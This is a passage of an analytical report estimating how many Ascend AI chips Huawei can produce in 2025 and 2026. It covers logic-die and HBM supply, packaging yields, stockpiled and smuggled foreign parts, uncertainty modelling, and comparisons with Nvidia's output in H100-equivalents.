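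Memory and packaging both seem sufficient for 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000, the largest item in its total, comes from a Huawei production plan that Tom's Hardware reported. Factory capacity would have allowed more.

H100-equivalents also overstate the capability of the 950PR, because they count only computing speed. In Epoch AI's mix, the 750,000 950PRs have about three times the total computing speed of the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, but only 1.25 times the total memory bandwidth. An estimate that includes many 950PRs should give both total computing speed and total memory bandwidth.

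### Packaging

Once the logic dies and memory are on the interposer, the packaging firm mounts the interposer on a substrate, which connects the chip to its circuit board. Every joint has to work, so *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips with several dies, calculates the chance that the whole assembly succeeds. It raises the chance that each electrical bond works to the power of the number of bonds, raises the chance that each die is placed correctly to the power of the number of dies, and multiplies the two results.

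Outsiders don't know the success rates of Huawei's packagers, but the usual yield assumptions can be converted into a rate per part by assuming that every part has the same chance of attaching successfully. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks on its interposer, or ten parts in all. A packaging yield of 70 per cent therefore means that each part attaches successfully 96.5 per cent of the time, and a yield of 80 per cent means 97.8 per cent. A 950DT has six parts, or perhaps eight if it has separate dies for input and output. The same success rates would give it a yield of 75 to 87 per cent, so using the 910C's yield for the 950DT is slightly pessimistic once the packagers have learned the new design.

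The evidence for a packaging yield of 70 to 80 per cent is thin. Only CSIS's 75 per cent came from industry sources, while Epoch AI's 80 and AI Frontiers' 70 are assumptions. However, going from 70 to 80 per cent raises output by only 14 per cent. Packaging failures matter more when memory is short, because a bad 910C package can waste eight good stacks. CXMT's HBM also has a 70 per cent stacking yield, a separate loss that occurs before packaging, and an estimate has to apply both.

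China's packaging capacity is harder to estimate. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for CoWoS, its version of this process, according to ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM*, but Chinese firms don't publish comparable figures. An analyst can still calculate the capacity needed for a given output. The dies and stacks of a 910C cover about 2,130 mm², so at most 19 interposers fit on a wafer. Finishing a million 910Cs a year at a 75 per cent yield would take nearly 6,000 interposer wafers a month.

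Shipments give a rough minimum for packaging capacity. IDC says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. At a yield of about 75%, that implies about 760,000 packages started, or 1.5 million a year, unless many of the accelerators came from stock. Packaging is therefore unlikely to have limited Huawei at its 2026 volume. A forecast of several million chips for 2027 is well above this rate, and without evidence of new packaging lines it is an upper bound.

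## Stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts

Huawei finished about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, all of them models that need HBM, although Chinese factories made hardly any HBM that year. It could do this because it had stockpiled foreign memory and logic dies before US rules cut off the supply. A country with a stockpile of parts can finish more chips than its own factories could support, but its output can fall when the stockpile runs out, even if those factories are expanding.

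An estimate therefore needs a running account of each part:

closing stock = opening stock + additions − use

use = finished chips × parts per chip ÷ packaging yield

Additions to the stock include domestic output, legal imports and smuggled parts. Dividing by packaging yield accounts for parts lost in failed packages. Dies and memory need separate ledgers, and so does each type of memory stack if the chips cannot use them interchangeably. A negative closing stock means that one of the estimates is wrong or the ledger is missing a source of supply.

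### The dies TSMC made

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei Ascend 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The US blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

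The number of dies is an outside estimate. The Japan Times (2025) quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, as saying that TSMC made nearly 3 million "chips" matching Sophgo's design and that they probably went to Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) specifies that these are dies. Patel and colleagues' figure of 2.9 million is almost the same, and the two may rest on the same evidence. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million.

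TSMC's potential fine provides a rough check on these estimates. The company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and the rules cap such fines at twice the value of the illegal sales, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). That implies sales of at least $500 million. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have paid for 50,000 wafers, which carry 4 million Ascend dies. At TSMC's 2020 defect density, about 2 million of those would be flawless, close to the officials' figure. A total of 2.9 million would require a 72 per cent yield, which is plausible if the count includes dies with a few dead cores. The two estimates could therefore describe the same wafers, though the wafer price is a guess.

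TechInsights also did the later teardown of the 910C, which found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the teardown covered multiple samples and that the HBM was of an older generation. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. If so, Huawei was building its best chip of 2025 from dies it had ordered before TSMC cut Sophgo off.

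A teardown is good evidence of who made the parts in a sample, but weaker evidence of how many other chips contain the same parts. If SMIC had made the dies for half of all 910Cs, five samples picked at random would all contain TSMC dies only about 3 per cent of the time. But researchers cannot pick samples at random, and the ones they get may come from one batch. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained by April 2025 used TSMC dies. TSMC probably made most of the early dies.

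Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The ledger below uses these figures to check their forecast. It treats all the 2024 chips as 910Bs and assumes an 80 per cent packaging yield and no dies from SMIC.

| Logic dies from TSMC | Sum | Dies |
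|---|---|---|
| Received | – | 2.90 million |
| Used in 2024 | 507,000 ÷ 0.8 | 0.63 million |
| Used in 2025 | (152,000 + 653,000 × 2) ÷ 0.8 | 1.82 million |
| Left at the end of 2025 | 2.90 − 0.63 − 1.82 | 0.44 million |

At the 2025 rate of use, 440,000 dies would last about three months, until the end of March 2026. Any dies from SMIC would make the stock last longer, so June is a reasonable estimate of when it would run out. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, SMIC must have supplied at least 460,000.

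The TSMC dies mattered most in 2024 and early 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025. Those alone would have been enough for that year's chips, though some would have arrived late in the year.

### Can Huawei get more dies from abroad?

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, tried to prevent a repeat with its foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau concluded that some restricted chips have fewer transistors, that designers can misstate a chip's performance, and that a foundry may be unable to detect this from the design file.

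Under the new rule, a foundry needs a licence to send an advanced logic chip anywhere in the world unless the bureau has approved the designer, the designer meets the rule's criteria, or an approved packaging firm can verify the chip's details. The rule relies on the process node and the transistor count, which manufacturers can check themselves. Foundries must also vet new customers and report on those that pose a higher risk. They had to comply from 31 January 2025.

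CSIS thought the rule would probably stop Chinese AI firms from getting restricted chips made at TSMC, though it saw a remaining risk that an approved company would abuse its status. Patel, Nishball and Xie mention a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another firm. An estimate should assume no new foreign dies from February 2025 and treat any additions as a separate scenario.

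Huawei may still benefit from TSMC indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes Huawei's data-centre processors and the switches that connect its Ascends. These parts aren't counted in the die ledger, but they free up SMIC wafers for AI chips.

### The memory that arrived before the ban

Huawei had months of warning before the HBM ban took effect. Bloomberg reported the American plan in August 2024, and Washington announced the controls on 2 December, giving companies until 31 December to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that last month alone. They put Samsung's direct shipments at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million, so more than half of the total arrived after the announcement.

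Patel and colleagues say the ban covers memory more advanced than HBM2E, the generation that makes up most of the stock. The law firm Covington (2024) says the ban covers every HBM stack in production at the time. If HBM2E had remained legal, Huawei could have kept restocking, and the estimate would need to include legal imports. Covington's reading is the safer one for a question of law, and it implies that legal imports were zero from January 2025.

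Epoch AI starts from the 13 million stacks, at 16 GB each, and assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in the Ascend chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, using an 80 per cent packaging yield.

| Memory | Sum | 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In China before the ban | – | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
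| Used in 610,000 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

The 2.8 million stacks hold 44.8 million GB of memory. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stacks are enough to begin packaging 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 work after packaging.

That result is sensitive to its assumptions because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks are enough for 1.04 million 910Cs, and the chips already made used the equivalent of 760,000, counting each 910B as half a 910C, which leaves 280,000. Lowering the packaging yield from 80 per cent to CSIS's figure of 75 per cent reduces the remainder to 215,000. Raising Huawei's share of the stacks from 80 to 90 per cent instead increases it to 410,000.

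A bigger uncertainty is what the 13 million covers. Epoch AI assumes China stockpiled it in the last few months of 2024, so chips made earlier that year used none of it. Patel and colleagues describe it as the total China had procured. If it includes the memory in all 507,000 of the Ascends they count for 2024, and Huawei made 805,000 more in 2025, the same calculation leaves enough for only about 58,000 910Cs. This would explain why Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it will last into 2026. A range of 60,000 to 280,000 910Cs covers both readings.

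Epoch AI's split also leaves 2.6 million stacks for other Chinese designers. At four to eight stacks per chip and an 80 per cent packaging yield, that is enough for 260,000 to 520,000 chips, which count towards the national total but not Huawei's.

### Smuggled memory

Nobody has a count of the HBM that entered China illegally after 2024, so analysts infer it from company accounts. CoAsia and Faraday, which Epoch AI describes as distributors of Samsung memory, allegedly supplied HBM that reached China, and both publish monthly revenue. Epoch AI takes a baseline of normal revenue, treats anything above it as sales of smuggled HBM, and divides that excess by an assumed price of $15 per GB to get the quantity. It then assigns 80 per cent of the memory to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of China's AI chip production.

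In Epoch AI's model, memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough stockpiled memory to make 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026, raising that year's number from 280,000 to 430,000. Memory smuggled in 2026 supplies another 80,000 chips, the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

The 150,000 910Cs hold 19.2 million GB of memory. Allowing for failed packages and for the fifth of the memory that went to other firms, the distributors would have sold 30 million GB, worth $450 million at the assumed price of $15 per GB. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would mean only 75,000 chips. Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" for estimating what a huge smuggling operation would cost, but using a low price to turn revenue into volume makes the volume estimate generous.

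Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. The price is only one source of uncertainty. A distributor's revenue can also rise because it found a legitimate customer or because memory prices rose, as they did in 2026. But the method also misses any supplier that does not publish its accounts. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the two companies' revenue had returned to normal, but did not rule out other sources.

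The type of memory is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT can use. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe the memory CoAsia was shipping in early 2025 as HBM2E, which the 950DT can't use. If the 2026 supply was also HBM2E, it would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

Smuggled memory is best counted on its own line. Epoch AI's 2026 total is about 1.27 million Ascend chips without it and 1.5 million with it. Smuggled Nvidia chips belong in neither figure because Chinese firms did not make them, though they add to the computing power in China.

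### Reporting two numbers

Stockpiled foreign parts are the reason to report fully domestic output alongside the total. For 2025, fully domestic output is tiny. Even if CXMT's production of HBM wafers had grown steadily from zero to 5,000 a month during the year, the stacks ready in time would have been enough for only about 20,000 910Cs.

| Huawei's output | Total | Fully domestic |
|---|---|---|
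| 2025 | about 800,000 | at most about 20,000 |
| 2026, Epoch AI's median | 1.5 million | 990,000, of which 240,000 have HBM |

Total output is the right measure of how much computing power Chinese firms can buy this year, since a foreign memory stack works as well as a Chinese one. Fully domestic output is needed to judge how China would fare once its stockpiles run out, or what the controls on factory tools and memory have achieved. An official ceiling such as Kessler's 200,000 can't be tested until it is clear whether it refers to total or fully domestic output.

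This choice matters in the argument over Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary, questioning a decision to let Nvidia sell the chip to China. The decision had reportedly drawn on estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise sharply in 2026. The chairman cited the TechInsights teardown as evidence that the 910C used parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale.

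Whether China can do without Nvidia in future years depends on its fully domestic output, so the letter was right to ask where the parts came from. The teardown supports the letter's case on memory, but it is much weaker evidence about logic dies, because Huawei had good reason to use the TSMC dies it already owned, regardless of what SMIC could make. The case on memory is also weaker for 2026 if the 950PR doesn't use HBM, as Epoch AI believes.

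## Running the whole estimate, with its uncertainty

The master formula needs a figure for every step from wafer to finished chip. Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 supplies the figures for logic dies. He starts from 60,000 advanced wafers a month, allocates 75 per cent of them to Huawei and assumes that Huawei uses half of its share for AI chips. He uses about 80 dies per wafer and an average yield of 47 per cent.

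| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers in the year | 60,000 × 12 | 720,000 |
| Huawei's wafers | 720,000 × 0.75 | 540,000 |
| Wafers for Ascend chips | 540,000 × 0.5 | 270,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 270,000 × 80 | 21.6 million |
| Working dies | 21.6 million × 0.47 | 10.2 million |

Grunewald's own median is 9.4 million. Ten million dies would make about 5 million pairs for the 910C, and a 70 per cent packaging yield would leave 3.6 million finished chips.

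Memory allows far fewer. The forecasts for Chinese HBM in 2026 run from 2 million to 7 million stacks, and each 910C takes eight.

| HBM stacks | 910Cs started | 910Cs finished at 70% | Logic dies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 | 0.5 million |
| 7 million | 875,000 | about 610,000 | 1.75 million |

Huawei would therefore use between 5 and 17 per cent of its working dies, and the rest would wait for memory.

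The die count is a high estimate, because 60,000 wafers a month may be the rate at the end of the year rather than the average. With an eight-month lag, the two growth paths to 60,000 imply that the chips finished in 2026 come from 267,000 to 510,000 wafers. At the same shares and a 30 per cent yield, those wafers give 2.4 million to 4.6 million dies, enough for 840,000 to 1.6 million 910Cs. Even the low end is above the 610,000 that the most generous memory figure allows.

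### A check on units

Confusing monthly with annual output distorts an estimate more than a poor guess at yield. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers carry only 1.6 million dies, including the bad ones. At a 30 per cent yield, that is 480,000 working dies a month, or 5.8 million a year, so they must have meant per year. This fits their statement that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could make tens of millions a year, since 45,000 wafers a month would give 13 million working dies a year at the same yield. Copying the monthly figure into a model would overstate the supply of dies twelvefold.

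The quickest way to test a claimed output is to multiply the number of wafers by the dies per wafer, assuming that every die works. If the claim exceeds the result, somebody has confused months with years or dies with chips, or has the wrong number of wafers.

### The chips Huawei can make in 2026

The 910C calculation leaves out the 950PR, which probably needs no HBM, and the 910Cs that Huawei can still make from stockpiled foreign memory.

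| Chip and memory | How the figure arises | Central | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, without HBM | Huawei's reported shipping plan | 750,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| 910C, stockpiled HBM | Midpoint of the two readings of the stockpile | 170,000 | 60,000–280,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 700,000 stacks × 0.75 ÷ 4 × 0.8 | 105,000 | 30,000–300,000 |
| Total without smuggled HBM | | about 1.03 million | |

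The range for the 950PR, a third either way, is a guess because nobody has published one. Smuggled HBM would add as many as 230,000 chips if Epoch AI's speculative scenario is right. The central total is about 240,000 below the 1.27 million that Epoch AI's model gives without smuggling. Roughly half of the difference comes from the stockpile and half from a lower figure for CXMT.

These lines assume that SMIC can supply the logic dies, which needs checking. Epoch AI's larger mix of 1.5 million chips includes 1.07 million 950s, which need about 2.7 million small dies. At a 34 per cent yield, those dies take 55,000 wafers. The other 430,000 chips are 910Cs, which need 1.08 million large dies. TSMC's leftover stock covers perhaps 440,000 of those, and the rest take about 26,000 wafers at a 30 per cent yield. The total is about 81,000 wafers, which is below the 100,000 to 191,000 available for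 Ascends.

SMIC can therefore supply the dies in the central case, but not in every case. If the 950's dies yield 23 per cent and the 910C's 20 per cent, the same chips need 121,000 wafers, which is more than the bottom of the supply range. If supply were also at the bottom of that range, logic dies would limit output and Huawei would fall roughly a sixth short. Judging how likely this combination is requires probabilities as well as ranges.

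### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation replaces each input with a spread of possible values and runs the formula thousands of times. It works as follows:

1. Give every uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Work out how many chips the dies allow and how many the memory allows, for each chip model, and keep the smaller.
4. Multiply by the packaging yield, add up the models and record the total.
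5. Repeat about 10,000 times and sort the results.

The 5,000th result is the median. The 1,000th and 9,000th are the ends of an 80 per cent range, with one run in ten below it and one in ten above.

The distributions should fit the kind of quantity. Yields and shares must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, and the beta distribution does that. An amount such as a number of wafers can't be negative but could turn out several times larger than expected. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, suits it better than the bell curve itself. An analyst can build one from the two ends of an 80 per cent range:

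median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and the middle 80 per cent of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide.

Grunewald's 80 per cent range for HBM, 2.5 million to 18.6 million stacks, gives a median of 6.8 million, close to the 7 million he reports, and a σ of 0.78. The average of that distribution is 9.3 million, because a few very high outcomes pull it up. Using the average in the formula instead of the median gives a third more chips, even though both come from the same distribution. Similar skew probably also explains why multiplying Grunewald's inputs gives 10.2 million dies while his median is 9.4 million.

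### Why single best guesses overstate output

Suppose there are enough logic dies for either 400,000 or 800,000 chips, with equal probability, and the same is true of memory. Each input is enough for 600,000 chips on average, so a calculation using averages gives 600,000. But if the two inputs are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes.

| Logic dies allow | Memory allows | Chips finished |
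|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 400,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

Average output is 500,000 chips. A shortage of either part limits output, so a larger-than-expected supply of one helps only if there is enough of the other. Average output therefore can't exceed the lower of the two parts' average supplies, each counted as the number of chips it could make.

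The size of the shortfall depends on whether the inputs move together. If dies and memory are always both high or both low, only the cases in the top and bottom rows are possible, and the average returns to 600,000. If one is high whenever the other is low, output is always 400,000.

The shortfall also disappears when one input is always much scarcer. If dies allow at least 840,000 910Cs and memory allows at most 610,000, memory sets the limit in every run, and average output is the average number of chips that memory allows. The shortfall will matter more as CXMT expands. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could also fit less memory to each unit of computing power, which would need more logic per chip and could make SMIC's wafers the limit. In a year when dies and memory are about equally scarce, a model that uses only best guesses will overestimate output.

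### Inputs that move together

Correlation also changes the uncertainty within one branch. If the 80 per cent ranges are 20,000 to 45,000 advanced wafers a month and a yield of 20 to 40 per cent, multiplying the two low ends gives the equivalent of 4,000 fully working wafers a month, and multiplying the two high ends gives 18,000. If both inputs are lognormal and independent, the 80 per cent range for the product is narrower, about 5,000 to 14,500, because they are rarely both very low or both very high.

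If wafer count and yield always rise and fall together, the range widens to the full 4,000 to 18,000. If they move in opposite directions, the range becomes very narrow, because 20,000 wafers at 40 per cent give 8,000 and 45,000 at 20 per cent give 9,000.

Both kinds of link exist in China. SMIC needs inspection tools to add capacity and to improve yield, so better access to them would raise both. Suddenly opening new factories would add wafers but lower the average yield. The logic and memory branches are linked too, because SMIC and CXMT both depend on ASML's immersion scanners, and an end to servicing would hurt both firms at once. The simplest way to include such links is to draw the shared cause first. Each run of a simulation can draw whether servicing continues, then draw both firms' wafers and yields from distributions that fit that outcome.

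Some inputs appear in more than one place, and each run must use the same value throughout. Lowering packaging yield from 80 to 70 per cent, for example, cuts the central figure for 950DTs only from 105,000 to 92,000. But it also means Huawei used more memory on the chips it made in 2024 and 2025, so less of the stockpile is left. On Epoch AI's account of the stockpile, the remaining 910Cs fall from 280,000 to 150,000. On the other reading, the memory would have run out before the end of 2025. Drawing separate packaging yields for past and future production would leave out this link.

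### Which inputs matter most

You can rank the inputs by changing one at a time from the low to the high end of its range while holding the others at their central values. The table does this for Huawei's 2026 output, starting from 1.03 million chips.

| Input | Range tried | Total output | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR output | 500,000–1 million | 780,000–1.28 million | 500,000 |
| Chinese HBM, 24 GB stacks | 200,000–2 million | 950,000–1.22 million | 270,000 |
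| Smuggled HBM | None, or enough for 230,000 chips | 1.03–1.26 million | 230,000 |
| Foreign stockpile | 60,000–280,000 910Cs | 920,000–1.14 million | 220,000 |
| Packaging yield | 70–80% | 920,000–1.03 million | 110,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 65–95% | 1.01–1.05 million | 40,000 |
| Wafers for Ascends | 100,000–191,000 | 1.03 million | None |
| SMIC's yield on Ascend dies | Lowest to highest | 1.03 million | None |

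SMIC's wafers and yield, which get most of the public debate, affect the estimate least, but only while memory and Huawei's own plans set the output. If HBM stopped being scarce, wafers and yield would matter most. Changing one input at a time also misses the case where wafers and yield are both poor, which a simulation would catch.

The first row depends on whether the 950PR really does without HBM, a yes-or-no question that a range can't capture. If the chip needs ordinary HBM, Chinese factories could not have supplied enough of it for 750,000 chips. CXMT's 700,000 stacks hold 16.8 million GB, enough for only 131,000 packages of 128 GB even if Huawei got every stack and made no 950DTs. A modeller can give each answer a probability, but a median across the two cases describes neither, so it is better to report them separately.

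You can approximate the range for the main case without a simulation. If the first three lines of the estimate are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the distance from the total to each end of its range is roughly the square root of the sum of the squares of the matching distances for the three lines. This gives 740,000 to 1.36 million chips without smuggled memory. The result is rough because the range for the 950PR was a guess and the other two may not be exact 80 per cent ranges.

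### Three models compared

| | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Dies and memory, mostly single figures | Dies and memory, as probability distributions | Memory from four sources, each matched to a chip |
| Logic dies | 2.9 million from TSMC, plus SMIC's output | 9.4 million in 2026 | Assumed sufficient |
| Chinese HBM in 2026 | About 2 million stacks | About 7 million stacks | Enough for 240,000 950DTs |
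| Chips in 2025 | 805,000 | – | 800,000 |
| Chips in 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Memory for about 610,000 910Cs | 1.5 million |

The close match for 2025 is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million foreign stacks as Patel and colleagues and takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, so an error in either would affect both models.

The two estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of five or six, though they roughly agree about Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues thought it would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. The gap comes from the foreign stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory, which add 1.26 million chips to Epoch AI's estimate and none to Patel and colleagues'. Patel and colleagues did not think SMIC was the obstacle, because they calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were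 no limit.

Their conversion from stacks to chips seems to leave out packaging losses, since two million stacks divided by eight is exactly 250,000. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, does the same in converting a SemiAnalysis projection of 2.2 million stacks into 275,000 910Cs. With a packaging yield of 70 to 80 per cent, those 2.2 million stacks would make 190,000 to 220,000 chips.

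Grunewald's method is the most useful of the three for showing uncertainty, but his memory figure now looks too high, given CXMT's slow start with HBM.

Epoch AI's model fits the actual chips best because it matches each type of memory to the chip that can use it. Its weakness is that half of its total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a reported shipping plan and not from a calculation of capacity. Epoch AI notes that its median matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. If both numbers come from Huawei's own plans, the match is weak evidence of what Huawei's suppliers can produce.

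### From chips to computing power

Converting a count into H100-equivalents starts from total processing performance, or TPP, the measure that US export rules use to compare chips. It multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with:

TPP = speed × bits per number

AI chips can calculate with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits, called FP16, FP8 and FP4. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but the arithmetic less exact. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Its TPP is about 15,800 in both formats because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves.

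A chip's H100-equivalent is its TPP divided by 15,800. The Ascend 950 runs at about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C can't calculate in FP8, so Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds instead. Epoch AI's totals imply a factor of 0.79 for the 910C.

Applying the factors to its 2026 mix gives the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table also ranks the chips by the ratio of their memory bandwidth to the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

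| Chip | Number | H100s each, by speed | Total, by speed | Bandwidth | Total, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 358,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 411,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 4.0 TB/s | 382,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 | | 1.15 million |

The 950PR contributes the most computing speed and the least bandwidth. The 950DT contributes under a fifth of the speed but a third of the bandwidth. The speed column is the better guide for training and prefill, and the bandwidth column is better for decode. A few hundred thousand extra 950DTs would add more bandwidth than the same number of 950PRs. The smaller estimate of 1.03 million chips equals about 570,000 H100s in computing speed.

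Rated speeds need two corrections. First, some chips ship with cores switched off. Lockwood's reference pages on AI hardware list the first 950PR card at 804 trillion FP8 operations a second, about a fifth below the full specification. If every 950PR ran at that speed, the 2026 total would fall from 880,000 to about 806,000. Second, chips differ in how much of their rated speed users get. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 80 per cent as high. Counting each 910C as 0.6 of an H100 would take another 81,000 off the total. Both corrections are smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips Huawei makes.

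### Against Nvidia's output

American policymakers have wanted these numbers mainly to judge whether Huawei can replace Nvidia. In the 2026 model, Nvidia produces 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and the average Ascend is about 15 per cent as fast as the average Nvidia chip. Huawei's output therefore has just under 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts the figure at no more than 6 per cent, even at the extremes of its uncertainty range. Measured by memory bandwidth, it would be between 5 and 6 per cent.

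The gap is much larger if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve enough to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More memory would help Huawei less in 2028 than in 2026, because its chips would be weaker relative to Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI calls implausible, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

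McGuire reached a similar answer in late 2025 with a simpler method. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles each number. Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and 10.1 million chips in the same years. Even in the aggressive case, the computing power Huawei produces falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

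McGuire's description of the evidence has problems, however. McGuire describes the aggressive estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 that September. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 1.5 million dies and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The first figure looks like SemiAnalysis's potential output in chips, which would need about 2.5 million dies, and the second looks like its forecast for 2026. McGuire's extreme case was therefore close to other analysts' central estimate. The conclusion still holds, because the aggressive case already allows for that many chips.

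IFP compared five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, including the Commerce Department's and SemiAnalysis's. Measured in equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip that counts as 3.8 H100s, they ranged from 40,000 to 146,000, or 1 to 4 per cent of American output. The highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest, but the difference in share was only about three percentage points. For 2026, IFP expected 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent.

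IFP calculated Nvidia's output from the company's accounts, a method that doesn't work for Huawei, which publishes no comparable figures. It projected $154.7 billion of data-centre revenue for Nvidia's 2026 financial year. It assumed that 80 per cent of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, at an average price of $45,796, and that the rest were H100s. That gives about 3.7 million chips, equivalent to 2.31 million B300s. Nvidia used 63 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity, so IFP divided by 0.63 to include Google, Amazon and the other American designers, for a total equivalent to 3.67 million B300s.

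Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's should not be compared directly with its output as a share of all American production, because the denominators differ. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei equals about 232,000 B300s. That is 3.4 per cent of the 6.89 million that IFP expected all American firms to produce in 2026, and above the top of IFP's range for Huawei. The output of China's other designers should be added on the same basis. Bernstein, an investment firm that IFP cites, estimated their output at half of Huawei's, while Epoch AI's model implies about a quarter. The national total for 2026 would then be 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

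The choice of number format can change the comparison by more than this. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if AI firms calculate in FP8, and 49 times as much if they use FP4. Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The 49 is too high because IFP assumes that Huawei's chips can't use FP4. That was true of the 910C, but the 950 runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and it makes up about 70 per cent of the Ascends in Epoch AI's mix for 2026. Nvidia still gains more than Huawei from switching to FP4.

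Precise estimates of Chinese output matter more when the question is how much exports would add. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sends China 3 million H200s in 2026. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so these would count as about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei and 5.3 times the more cautious one. McGuire judged that China could not make that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's model supports this for chips with Chinese HBM, which reach only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. McGuire's judgment may not hold for total output, because Huawei could also build more chips with slower memory if SMIC had the wafers.

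## Checking the estimate against sales, leaks and later events

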